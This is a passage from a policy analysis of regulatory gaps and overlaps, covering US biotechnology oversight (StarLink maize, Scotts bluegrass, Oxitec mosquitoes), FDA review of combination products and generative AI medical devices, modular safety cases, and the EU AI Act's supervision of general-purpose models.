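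The White House chose this arrangement in the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986). A working group of agencies had spent two years studying whether genetic engineering needed new legislation. It concluded that existing laws were mostly adequate, because they could protect the public immediately and companies already knew how they worked. The group also thought a single statute was impractical, because genetic engineering would produce drugs, foods, pesticides and industrial microbes, which different agencies already regulated.

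The framework divides the work by product use, with one agency for each use where possible. If several agencies must review the same product, one leads and they coordinate their reviews. The Department of Agriculture leads on plants, for example, and the EPA on microbes that serve as pesticides. The White House predicted that the policy would reduce concerns about overlapping reviews (Reagan Library, 1986).

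The framework did less to address gaps. It said that the agencies "together should cover the full range" of engineered organisms, but gave none of them residual authority. As a policy statement, it could not create powers that Congress had not granted. Fogelman, an early legal critic, pointed out that Congress had designed none of these laws for biotechnology. The agencies' jurisdictions had overlaps, gaps and grey areas, and developers might seek out the most lenient agency.

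The government updated the framework in 2017. According to EPA's *Update to the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology* (2017), the new version has diagrams of each agency's role, case studies of how a developer might navigate the framework, and a table of responsibilities by product type. The Center for Food Safety, a campaign group, complained in *2017 Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology Released* (2017) that the update merely clarified existing responsibilities and left the rules unchanged.

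### One maize variety, three reviews

All three agencies reviewed StarLink, a maize variety from the 1990s. It contained a bacterial gene for Cry9C, a protein that kills the European corn borer and certain other insects. It also had genes that let it survive a common weedkiller.

The Department of Agriculture asked whether the maize might be a plant pest, something that harms other plants directly or indirectly. GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008) describes the usual procedure. The developer notifies the department of its field trials or, for riskier crops, applies for a permit, and must keep the trial plants from mixing with others. It can then petition the department to deregulate the crop, which would let anyone plant it without further oversight under the plant-pest law. The department deregulated StarLink in 1998.

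The EPA reviewed the Cry9C protein and its gene as a pesticide because they are meant to kill insects. Under the two legal tests described in the EPA's *White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein Produced by StarLink Corn* (2008), the pesticide's benefits had to outweigh its risks, and there had to be a "reasonable certainty" that residues in food would do no harm. *StarLink Corn Controversy* (Segarra and Rawson, 2001) reports that the EPA permitted trials on 3,305 acres in 28 states in March 1997. Developers need such a permit only for trials covering more than ten acres in total. For smaller trials, the EPA generally relies on the Department of Agriculture's containment rules, as long as no residue can reach food without the EPA's approval.

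The FDA dealt with the rest of the food. StarLink's developer compared its nutrients, toxins and allergens with those of ordinary maize, and the FDA accepted the developer's data showing that the two were essentially the same apart from the new insecticide.

| Agency | What it examined in StarLink | Its power before sale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Agriculture | Possible harm to other plants | Controls planting and movement until it deregulates the crop | Deregulated |
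| EPA | The insecticidal protein, in the field and in food | Can refuse to register the pesticide | Registered for animal feed and industrial use only |
| FDA | The food apart from the insecticide | Developers consult it voluntarily | Accepted the developer's data |

The three agencies duplicate less of each other's work than might be expected. The FDA leaves the safety of the insecticide to the EPA, then enforces the EPA's limits on residues in food. It therefore excludes one aspect of a product from its review, as the FAA does under its current rule on satellites. However, the FAA must check that a satellite has its other licences, and none of the three biotechnology agencies has an equivalent duty, so the developer keeps its own list of the approvals it needs.

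The FDA's part has the weakest legal basis, because the agency has no duty to examine an engineered food before sale. Companies have mostly filled this legal gap by consulting the FDA voluntarily. The agency had completed 72 consultations by July 2008, and in its experience companies do not sell an engineered crop until they have a letter saying that the FDA has no further questions. They probably wait because a food manufacturer would be nervous about buying a crop without the letter. The FDA proposed in 2001 to make notification compulsory, but GAO found in 2008 that the agency had not finished the rule and thought the voluntary system sufficient.

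### StarLink: approved for cattle, found in taco shells

The EPA could not rule out that Cry9C, the protein engineered into StarLink maize, would cause allergies. The protein did not resemble any known allergen, but it survived heat and broke down slowly in simulated digestive fluids, which are warning signs. No test can show definitively whether a new protein will become an allergen. The EPA therefore registered StarLink in 1998 only for domestic animal feed and industrial uses such as biofuel, and required the developer to keep it out of human food. Farmers had to sign agreements covering their StarLink and any other maize within 660 feet of it.

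Segarra and Rawson note that split approvals of this sort were common for conventional pesticides, because the EPA approves each chemical for particular crops. A farmer can choose which field to spray, but an insecticide inside the grain stays there wherever the grain is taken, and pollen can carry its gene into the next field. Dealers also mix maize from many farms. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology reports that observers criticised the EPA's decision because the market had no established system for keeping batches apart.

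In September 2000 a coalition of groups opposed to biotechnology announced that its tests had found StarLink DNA in Kraft taco shells. Kraft recalled the shells within days, and recalls of more than 300 products followed. Segarra and Rawson write that the FDA recalled the products, while GAO says that the food industry recalled them at the FDA's request. The developer, by then called Aventis, asked the EPA on 12 October to cancel StarLink's registration, according to EPA's *White Paper on the Possible Presence of Cry9C Protein*. Aventis also agreed to pay for buying up that year's crop, at an estimated cost of $60 million to $100 million.

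StarLink always covered less than 0.5% of American maize land, but one study that GAO cites estimated that growers lost $26 million to $288 million in revenue in the first year. Another found that maize prices fell by 6.8% for a year, though the Department of Agriculture thought good weather or weaker demand might explain some of the fall. Japan, the largest foreign buyer, had not approved StarLink for any use, and American maize sales there dropped by more than 20%.

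StarLink seems to have done little or no harm to health. The EPA's scientific advisers gave Cry9C a medium likelihood of being an allergen, but thought the small amounts in food were unlikely to sensitise anyone. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention studied people who had reported reactions and could not confirm that StarLink had caused them. Mills and grain handlers went on testing for years. EPA (2008) announced that the government would stop recommending the tests, based on the results of more than 4 million of them. By then the highest estimates of daily exposure had fallen from 57 micrograms a person to 0.007.

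The EPA had the power and the duty to examine StarLink's allergy risk, and it did. The case was therefore not a gap as defined here. The trouble came from a division between food and other uses that users did not follow. Some could not have followed it, because a farmer whose field had caught StarLink pollen might not know that his maize was now illegal in food.

The EPA stopped approving engineered crops for feed alone and began requiring developers to supply a quick test for the inserted gene. The Biotechnology Industry Organization, a trade body, welcomed the end of feed-only approvals in *BIO reaffirms support of EPA decision to end 'split' biotech crop approvals* (2001). It had called for that change within days of the Kraft recall.

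Some people still wanted exceptions for crops not meant for food, such as plants that make vaccines or industrial chemicals. An incident in 2002 weakened their case. The company ProdiGene had engineered maize to make a protein for a pig vaccine, and some of it came up among soybeans on a former trial site. Government inspectors ordered the company to remove the maize, but the soybeans went to a grain store first. The Department of Agriculture had 500,000 bushels of soybeans destroyed.

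### After approval

GAO counted six unauthorised releases of engineered crops between 2000 and 2008 that reached the food or feed supply, or crops destined for it. Outside testers detected four, a developer detected one, and a government inspection detected only one, ProdiGene's. The EPA had delegated most inspections of the field trials it regulated to the states, and neither the EPA nor the states had made those inspections a priority.

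GAO recommended that the three agencies jointly monitor crops already on the market. The Department of Agriculture replied that its regulations let it monitor only crops it still regulated. The EPA saw no need for further monitoring of insecticidal crops, and the FDA saw none for food. Each agency's explanation was reasonable, but no agency was left responsible for noticing unexpected effects. Eight years later, in *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), GAO still urged the Department of Agriculture to improve its oversight and learn more about unintended mixing with other crops.

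### A grass outside the rules

Scotts, a lawn-care company, engineered a Kentucky bluegrass to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. In July 2011 the Department of Agriculture decided that its biotechnology rules did not cover the grass. Those rules applied only if the plant, the inserted DNA or the organism that carried the DNA into the plant was a plant pest. Developers often use *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that causes tumours in plants, as the carrier. Scotts instead took DNA from other plants and shot it into the grass's cells with a gene gun. If Scotts had used the bacterium, it would have needed the department's clearance for field trials of a grass with the same trait.

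The department knew that engineered grass could spread. Scotts had earlier tested a weedkiller-resistant creeping bentgrass, which did fall under the rules, and evidence in a lawsuit showed that it had pollinated wild relatives. In 2007 the company agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, the maximum under the statute, over its handling of the trials.

The bluegrass decision exposed a gap. A glyphosate-resistant grass might spread into places where people rely on glyphosate to control it. The EPA regulates the weedkiller but does not treat resistance to it as a pesticide, and the FDA's concern is food. The Department of Agriculture had a second power, over noxious weeds, which applies regardless of how a plant was made. But it had no duty to examine every engineered plant as a possible weed before release, and it declined to restrict the bluegrass as a noxious weed.

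The department had anticipated this problem and proposed in October 2008 to add weed risk to its biotechnology rules. According to GAO, the department explained that the change would eliminate "potential gaps that may occur as genetic engineering techniques continue to advance". The proposal was still pending when Scotts asked about its bluegrass, and the department withdrew the proposal in 2015.

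### Mosquitoes: animal drug or pesticide

The FDA regulates most engineered animals under animal drug law, on the theory that the inserted DNA is a drug because it changes the animal's body. The theory fits some animals better than others. An animal drug normally has to be safe for the animal that receives it, but the British company Oxitec engineered male mosquitoes to pass on a gene that kills their offspring, so that releasing enough of them would shrink the local population.

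An insect released to reduce the number of insects also looks like a pesticide. But American pesticide law excludes new animal drugs, so the EPA had no role as long as the FDA classed the mosquito as one. In 2016 the FDA completed an environmental review of a proposed trial in the Florida Keys. In October 2017 it issued guidance that moved such mosquitoes to the EPA by treating products meant to control mosquito populations as pesticides. Products meant to prevent disease would remain drugs.

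The two definitions overlapped, and the agencies resolved this without new legislation. Oxitec still lost time because it had to apply again to a different agency. It later switched to a newer strain, which the EPA cleared for trials in 2020. Two agencies thus examined the environmental effects of releasing engineered mosquitoes in the same islands, but for different strains.

The new boundary depends on what the developer says the product is for. People mostly want fewer of these mosquitoes because they carry dengue and other diseases. A company that promises fewer mosquitoes goes to the EPA, but it could take the same insect to the FDA if it promised less dengue instead. The boundary tells developers where to apply but does little to match the review to the risk.

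### What the reviews cost

The evidence on cost is thin, and much of it comes from industry. A 2011 survey by the consultancy Phillips McDougall, commissioned by the trade association CropLife International, put the average cost of bringing a new engineered crop trait to market at $136 million, including about $35 million for regulatory work. The regulatory figure covers approvals in several countries and does not separate the cost of useful safety tests from the extra cost of dealing with three American agencies. The high estimate of growers' losses from StarLink, $288 million, is about eight times the average regulatory cost of one trait.

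Delay is easier to see. By 2011 the Department of Agriculture was taking about three years to decide petitions, though its own rules set a deadline of 180 days. Missing the deadline did not count as approval, so late petitions stayed pending. The FDA approved a fast-growing salmon in 2015, roughly two decades after the developer first approached the agency. Even a short delay can be expensive in farming because, as Fogelman observed, an experiment that misses the right weather may have to wait a year.

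The regulation of engineered microbes draws similar complaints. According to the National Law Review's summary of a GAO report on biofertilisers, microbes that help crops obtain nutrients, researchers told GAO that the regulatory system is poorly equipped for engineered microbes and that this places a large burden on industry. Uncertainty can also cost companies money. In 2020 the EPA fined a company $300,000 for selling an unregistered biofertiliser.

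None of this shows how much time a single agency would save. StarLink went from its first large trial permit to an EPA approval in 14 months, so three agencies can move quickly. One agency did most of the salmon review, which took far longer.

### Whether old statutes are good enough

Supporters of the framework can point out that each agency already knew its subject. The EPA had assessed insecticides for years before anyone engineered maize to produce one, and a new biotechnology agency would have had to hire or borrow the same experts. Existing laws also immediately gave the government powers to inspect, fine and seize. Britain similarly relies on existing regulators for AI.

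The main objection is that coverage can depend on how a product was made. The White House said in 1992 that agencies should focus on a product's characteristics and risks, not on the process that created it. The bluegrass decision did the opposite, because using a gene gun put the grass outside the rules without making it less likely to spread. Another objection is that an old statute can fail even where it plainly applies. The pesticide law covered StarLink maize, but the EPA followed its practice for sprayed chemicals of approving one use at a time, which did not suit a living plant.

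In *Preparing for Future Products of Biotechnology* (2017), a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, found the existing laws flexible enough to cover a wide range of products but warned that the agencies' jurisdictions could leave gaps or redundancies. It also thought that small companies would struggle to navigate the system and that the number and variety of new products could overwhelm the agencies. It recommended a single point of entry for developers, which would help them find the right agency but would not give any agency new powers.

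In 2020 the Department of Agriculture tried to fix its part of the system with a rule that based review mainly on a plant's traits and exempted certain changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Critics thought the exemptions were too broad, and farm and environmental groups sued. In December 2024 a federal court in California set the rule aside because the department had not adequately justified it. The decision restored the older regulations, including the plant-pest test that had not covered the bluegrass.

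Calls for reform since then have focused on speed. In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a congressional advisory body, recommended simpler routes to market and exemptions for familiar products. That would free reviewers from easy cases, such as new versions of a well-known insect-resistant maize. But no one would have to review an unfamiliar plant that fits none of the old categories unless Congress acted or an agency chose to use a power such as its authority over noxious weeds.

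## Medical products: mixed products, excluded functions and general-purpose models

The FDA reviews medical products through three centres: one for drugs, one for devices such as pacemakers, and one for biological products such as vaccines. Many products fall into more than one category, such as a prefilled syringe, which is a device containing a drug. A 1990 law requires the FDA to put one centre in charge of each mixed product. A 2016 law removed some kinds of medical software from the FDA's authority, even when a company sells them together with a medical device. Companies are now building medical products on general-purpose AI models, which Congress did not have in mind when it passed either law.

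### Choosing a lead centre

A combination product combines a drug, a device or a biological product with at least one of the others. The parts may form one object, share a package, or come separately but be labelled for use together. Section 503(g) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the FDA to assign each combination product to a lead centre according to its "primary mode of action". Congress did not define that phrase, and companies could find the assignments unpredictable when slightly different products went to different centres. In a rule published in the Federal Register (2005), the FDA defined it as the single action expected to contribute most to the product's overall intended effect. The FDA takes up to three steps to choose the centre.

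1. It asks which action matters most. If knowledgeable experts would not doubt the answer, the centre responsible for that kind of action leads.
2. If the answer is unclear, the FDA looks for a centre that already regulates combination products raising similar questions of safety and effectiveness.
3. If no centre does, the product goes to the centre with the most expertise in the most significant questions that the product raises.

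A drug-coated stent needs only the first step. The stent is a scaffold that holds a coronary artery open, and its coating slowly releases a drug to stop new tissue from blocking the artery again. The FDA regards holding the artery open as the main action and the drug as an aid, so the device centre leads the review. A disc that a surgeon implants at a tumour site to release chemotherapy also combines a device and a drug, but its main action comes from the drug, so the drug centre leads.

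A contact lens that corrects vision and releases a glaucoma drug is harder to assign, because neither action is subordinate to the other. In the FDA's hypothetical example, no centre has yet reviewed such a lens, so the agency goes to step 3. It judges that the vision correction is routine and the drug is more difficult to review, so it chooses the drug centre. If a second company proposes the same lens, the FDA sends it to the drug centre at step 2, because there is now a precedent.

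The lead centre can consult the others, and the FDA can require separate applications for the drug and the device. Assigning a lead centre does not determine which legal requirements apply to each part.

A company that wants a formal decision files a "request for designation", proposing which FDA centre should review its product. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the company's proposal stands if the FDA does not decide within 60 days of filing. This rule is safer than the one in the Commerce Department's proposed space certificate, which would approve the activity itself if the office missed its deadline. If the FDA misses its deadline, the company gets only its preferred reviewer, and the product still has to pass the review.

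Few companies seem to rely on the deadline. Eastern Research Group's *Assessment of Combination Product Review Practices in PDUFA VI* (2020), commissioned by the FDA, covers 49 assignment reviews from late 2018 to early 2020. Only three followed the formal procedure, and the FDA decided each of them on time. The other 46 followed an informal version, which allows more discussion but has a 60-day target instead of a binding deadline. These took between 1 and 348 days from receipt to answer, with a median of 66. Companies caused part of the delay, and some were reluctant to hand over information that might get their product assigned to a centre they did not want.

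### Waiting for the other centre

The device centre may lead the review of a drug-eluting stent, but it still needs someone who understands the drug. FDA's *Combination Product Review, Intercenter Consult Process Study* (2015) used four focus groups and 18 staff interviews to examine how the centres consult each other. Consultations had increased dramatically since 2003, although the number of new applications had been fairly steady since 2007. Staff said the centres had different timetables, different standards of evidence and separate computer systems, and they often did not know whom to ask in another centre. Lead centres did not pay for the help they received, so consulted centres sometimes gave this work lower priority than reviews that brought in fees. Even so, most groups were meeting their deadlines.

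Eastern Research Group later examined 86 requests from the drug centre to the device centre. The drug centre sent 56% of them within the recommended time, and the device centre completed 34% by the date requested. Device reviewers said some of the deadlines were unreasonably short. Companies complained that they received comments about the device near or after the end of the FDA's 30-day safety review of a planned trial, or near or after their meeting with the FDA before a marketing application.

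Missing an internal deadline does not necessarily delay an approval, and the consultancy judged the process "fundamentally sound". Drug reviewers generally found the advice good once the device centre assigned someone to give it. The evidence of inconsistency is weaker than the evidence of delay. Staff told the 2015 study that differing standards made consistent outcomes difficult, and an industry survey found confusion. However, the study did not compare the centres' decisions on similar products.

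AI software can also be part of a combination product. The hospital assistant probably isn't, because it suggests doses of many different drugs. For much the same reason, the FDA treats empty, general-purpose drug-delivery equipment as a device rather than a combination product. If a company instead sold dosing software for use only with its own new insulin, the two together might well be a combination product, and the drug centre would probably lead the review. It could consult the device centre about the software. But none of the three centres is responsible for the model's other abilities, such as providing information about pathogens, so the drug centre would have no other centre to consult about those.

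### Functions the FDA leaves out

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software function from the legal definition of a medical device, including some for administration, patient records and general wellness. These exclusions are in section 520(o) of the food and drug statute. Section 520(o)(2) covers products that have both medical and excluded functions. The FDA may not regulate the excluded function as a device, but it may assess that function's impact on the functions it does review.

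The FDA's non-binding guidance *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) explains how this works. A function is a distinct purpose, so a product that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions. The FDA gives the same treatment to functions that are legally devices but need no review before sale, and to functions for which it has chosen not to enforce its rules. The manufacturer does most of the assessment by asking two questions about each of these "other functions".

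1. Could it affect the safety or effectiveness of the function under review? The two might share code, memory or a screen, or one might rely on the other's results.
2. If so, could it increase a risk or make the reviewed function perform worse?

If the second answer is yes, the manufacturer should include its analysis in the application. If the first answer is no, it can leave the other function out of the application and keep its reasoning on file, and an FDA inspector may ask to see it. The agency acknowledges that "an approved or cleared device may include functionality that FDA has not assessed". It intends to make this clear in the public summary of its decision, but busy doctors are unlikely to read the summary.

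Suppose that suggesting doses is a device function of the hospital assistant and drafting discharge letters is not. The FDA can assess whether the letter-drafting function might slow down or corrupt the dose suggestions, but that power does not extend to the quality of the letters themselves. A letter that omits a penicillin allergy could kill a patient without affecting the dose function.

This exclusion is much narrower than the FAA's old rule on satellites, which could exempt a whole satellite from review because it carried a radio. But the FAA leaves things out because another agency regulates them, and there may be no other agency that regulates what the FDA excludes. Even the check on side effects is optional, since Congress wrote that the FDA "may" assess them.

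The guidance advises manufacturers to separate the reviewed function from the others, for example by keeping its code and data apart. It also advises them to assume that an attacker may use one function to disrupt another. Both recommendations are hard to follow when a single general-purpose model drafts the letters and suggests the doses. The manufacturer can give each function its own instructions and block one from seeing the other's data, but a fault in the model may still affect both.

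A developer might argue that its model is only a platform, like a general-purpose computer. The FDA does not regulate general-purpose computers, though it may consider whether a phone could interfere with a medical app that runs on it. The comparison seems weak, because a phone runs somebody else's dose calculation while the model produces the dose. The statute also counts a component of a device as a device. However, that brings the model into the review only as a source of doses. The review does not cover the model's ability to help somebody break into a power company's computers, because that ability does not affect the dose function.

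### The same answer from a general chatbot

These rules apply only if the product is a device, which depends largely on what it is for. The statute covers articles "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease" and in its treatment or prevention. An app sold for diagnosing rashes is a device. A general chatbot might give the same answer about the same rash, perhaps using the same model, without being a device, because its developer offers it for writing, programming and answering questions of all kinds. The chatbot may pose more risk to the patient, since nobody has had to test it on rashes. Similarly, which agency regulated Oxitec's mosquitoes depended on whether the company claimed they would reduce the mosquito population or reduce disease.

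Relying on intended use spares the FDA from having to review every product that could help with a diagnosis, including search engines and kitchen scales. But the approach works best when a product has a few settled purposes. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA recognises that open-ended questions and variable answers make it harder to confine a generative AI product to its intended use. Such a product may begin a conversation with general information and end by telling the patient what to do. The agency is also considering whether a reminder to talk to a doctor makes such advice less directive.

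### Advice that a doctor can check

The 2016 law excludes decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describe. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, and it must support or advise a health professional. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

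The FDA relaxed its policy on these tools on 6 January 2026. It had been stricter about software that offers only one recommendation, and critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, said its approach went beyond the statute. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency will now generally not enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA did not define "clinically appropriate", as Arnold & Porter point out, so the seller will usually interpret it first.

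Some distinctions in the guidance are fairly clear. For example, according to AGG's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from established data such as weight, blood pressure and smoking history can avoid regulation, but software that predicts an imminent event cannot. The FDA also revised its policy on wellness products the same day. It will not focus its oversight on those that measure physiological parameters such as blood glucose, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

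Gonzalez and Newberger call it unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment (*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, 2026). They add that neither document specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented both as ways to promote AI innovation.

The hospital assistant might therefore be released without any FDA review, even though a wrong dose was the medical regulator's most obvious concern. The assistant works from patients' notes and advises doctors. If it also displays the patient's weight, kidney results and the relevant dosing guideline, its seller can argue that a doctor can check every suggestion. If only one dose is clinically appropriate, the seller can rely on the FDA's new restraint.

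The weak point in the seller's argument is whether a doctor can review the basis for a language model's answer. The model can list reasons, but these may not be what led it to the dose. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), safety engineers at the University of York, note in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that it is unclear how accurately the reasoning steps written out by OpenAI's o1 reflect what the model is doing. Doctors may also be too busy to check, or may come to trust a system that is usually right. Showing the source data helps more with unreliable explanations than with doctors' failure to check them.

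This exemption covers only advice to professionals, so a tool that gives the same advice to patients cannot use it. A tool that reads X-rays cannot use it either. A function that drafts a report from a chest X-ray is a device, but one that turns a doctor's notes into a letter probably is not.

### Generative AI before the FDA

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a discussion paper about medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The paper is not guidance and changes no rules. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA paper suggests judging risk on two scales. One runs from software that only informs to software that acts on its own, and the other measures how serious the consequences of a wrong answer would be.

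The FDA's device centre doubts that anyone can test every input such a product might receive, so it is considering an assessment modelled on the training of doctors. The manufacturer would first benchmark the product's medical knowledge, safety, communication and performance in different settings. It would then confirm the results under clinical conditions, for instance by running the product on old patient records or in a hospital without letting its answers affect care. Higher-risk products might need a full clinical study.

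The comparison with doctors is limited because a hospital that checks a doctor's qualifications can expect the same person to keep doing the work. By contrast, National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (2026) notes that many products rely on another company's AI, which may change after the device is on sale.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. That could bring useful tools to patients sooner, and some faults will appear only in real use. But monitoring depends on somebody noticing the error, and a wrong but plausible dose for a very ill patient may go unnoticed. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the government is already letting medical AI reach patients first, with its safety to be proved later. That page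 summarises another outlet's report on an FDA pilot scheme, so it is weak evidence of how many products the scheme covers or on what terms.

In late 2026 it was unclear whether the FDA had fully authorised any device built on a large language model. At least two generative AI products had "breakthrough" status, which gives a company more help from the FDA during development and review but does not allow it to sell the device. Cognita Chest X-Ray received this status in March and Aidoc's First Read in June (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Both draft reports on chest X-rays for a radiologist to check. The director of the FDA's digital health centre has said that the agency aims to issue formal guidance. It first has to work through hundreds of comments on the discussion paper from patients, providers and manufacturers (Reuter, *How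 should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026).

### The hospital assistant after an update

Now suppose the dose function is a device, the FDA has cleared it, and the hospital is using the assistant. Six months later, the developer of the underlying model replaces that model with a new version. The FDA considers the company that sells the assistant to be the manufacturer, so that company has to deal with the change.

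The manufacturer may know little about what has changed. Many of these products use third-party models whose developers disclose limited information about the training data or design. The manufacturer may get only a version number and some release notes. Its contract may let it keep the old version for a while, but a developer with thousands of other customers will not maintain that version forever.

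The manufacturer can also test the new model's answers. Suppose it runs 1,000 representative cases and finds no dangerous dose. If the true rate of dangerous doses is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The test rules out rates above roughly 3 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but a group of hospitals that requests 100,000 doses a year could still receive up to 300 dangerous ones. McDermid and colleagues note that safety engineers may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million operations, and ruling out a higher rate would take about three million cases without a dangerous dose. These estimates hold only if the test cases resemble what doctors will ask.

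The manufacturer must generally make a new submission to the FDA if the change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer initially makes this judgement itself and keeps a record, so the FDA may not hear about an update that the manufacturer considers minor.

Congress created another option in 2022. Under section 515C of the statute, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they should have. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a further submission. This works well for a company that regularly retrains its own software on more X-rays, but a new version of another company's model is harder to describe in advance. The manufacturer could instead promise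 to adopt a new version only if it makes no more errors than the old one on a fixed set of cases. But the FDA would then be approving a model that does not yet exist, based on a test that may miss its new faults.

| Possible effect of the new model | Who examines it before the hospital uses it |
|---|---|
| Different dose suggestions | The manufacturer, and the FDA if the effect could be significant and no authorised plan covers the change |
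| Letter drafting that disrupts the dose suggestions | The same |
| Worse letters, with no effect on doses | Perhaps the manufacturer or the hospital, but not the FDA |
| More ability to help with pathogens or hacking | Nobody under medical-device law |

The FDA's exclusions and its rules on changes thus limit its review of the new model to whether the doses are still safe. Other federal agencies test some frontier models for the dangers in the last row, and the European Union has a separate office for general-purpose models, but a manufacturer's submission to the FDA does not trigger a review by those agencies or that office.

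According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the discussion paper suggests that monitoring after sale may need to cover the underlying foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own version. This is only an idea for now, and it would be difficult to carry out. A manufacturer that sees only the model's answers can notice when they get worse, but it may be unable to tell whether the cause is the model, the manufacturer's instructions to it or a change in the hospital's records.

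### Joining the model's safety case to the product's

McDermid and colleagues call examining a model "upstream" safety and examining a product in its setting "downstream" safety. Upstream testers mostly ask what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack. Downstream engineers start with a particular harm and work out what could cause it, so they need to know the setting. A humanoid robot in a care home must limit the force it uses on frail people, while in a factory the most important requirement may be that maintenance staff can disable the robot before they start work.

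The car industry has tried assessing parts without knowing exactly how manufacturers will use them. The York engineers found this difficult even for an electric motor. A manufacturer might install one per wheel or one on an axle, and the assessment had to cover every arrangement. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses, so its developer cannot establish in advance that a hospital product built on it will be safe.

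They propose linking the two kinds of work in a modular safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The hospital assistant's safety case might have four connected parts.

- An argument about the general-purpose model would cover its dangerous capabilities and its safeguards, using the developer's tests.
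- An argument about the model as adapted for dosing would include how it retrieves patients' records and guidelines.
- An argument about the whole system would cover protections outside the model, such as a pharmacist's check or a fixed maximum dose.
- An ethical argument would weigh safety against privacy, fairness and the benefits to patients.

When the developer updates the model, the manufacturer could trace which claims in the other parts depend on the old version and need new evidence.

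The hard part is using general knowledge about a model to identify specific medical hazards. The York engineers suggest adapting a method from the chemical industry, in which analysts use prompts such as "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than". For dosing, analysts might use these to identify a missing dose, a dose of something the patient should not take at all, a tenfold overdose and the wrong drug. They would then ask which known weaknesses of the model could cause each one. For example, a model may perform badly on data unlike its training data, so if the developer trained it mostly on adults' records, a ward for newborns would be an obvious place to look for overdoses.

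The same analysis can reveal protections that are weaker than they appear. The hospital might use a second AI system to check the first one's doses. If both systems use the same underlying model, or models trained on the same data, the second may miss the first one's errors. A single update from the developer could also weaken both systems at once.

McDermid and colleagues admit that parts of this proposal are speculative. Engineers currently do much of their safety analysis by hand, which is far too slow for general-purpose models, and nobody has yet shown that people can reliably infer hazards on a hospital ward from broad findings about a model. Better tests might not solve this, because it is unclear how strongly anyone can argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability without understanding how the model works.

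The proposal also requires regulators to cooperate. Sector regulators lack the legal power and staff to consider risks outside their fields, as the paper observes of British and American shipping regulators. The paper therefore suggests that national AI regulators examine direct uses of general-purpose models and risks that cross several sectors. They would also advise the sector regulators, which would report wider problems back to them.

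For the hospital assistant, that would mean giving the FDA evidence about the model when the manufacturer first applies and again after important updates. Device law requires the manufacturer to apply, but the manufacturer may not have that evidence. It can ask the model's developer to agree in the contract to provide it, but a developer that earns most of its money from banks, schools and software firms has little reason to agree.

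## The European Union: one office for models, many authorities for products

The AI Act, a 2024 European Union law, requires a company that sells a general-purpose model to give information about it to the firms that build products on it. The Act covers both models and products but gives them different supervisors. The European Commission, the Union's executive, supervises the models through its AI Office. National authorities supervise most of the products, and testing organisations called notified bodies check some of them before sale. A hospital assistant sold in Europe would therefore have one supervisor for the model's knowledge of pathogens, which no regulator is assigned to review under American device law, and another for the doses the assistant recommends.

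The Union changed parts of this division before most of the product rules had taken effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law usually called the Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk products and exempted machinery from most of the Act. It also changed who supervises a product whose maker also developed the underlying model. The Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the original rules for high-risk systems were due to apply.

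### Models: duties on release, but no approval

Every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists these risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the most advanced group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

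A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the notice may arrive well before release. But the Act sets no waiting period and requires no permission, so the developer can release the model once it judges that it has met its duties. The Commission has no application to decide, so the Act needs no rule on whether a deadline missed by the Commission counts as consent or refusal.

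The Commission itself reviews models mostly after release. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk. A developer that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

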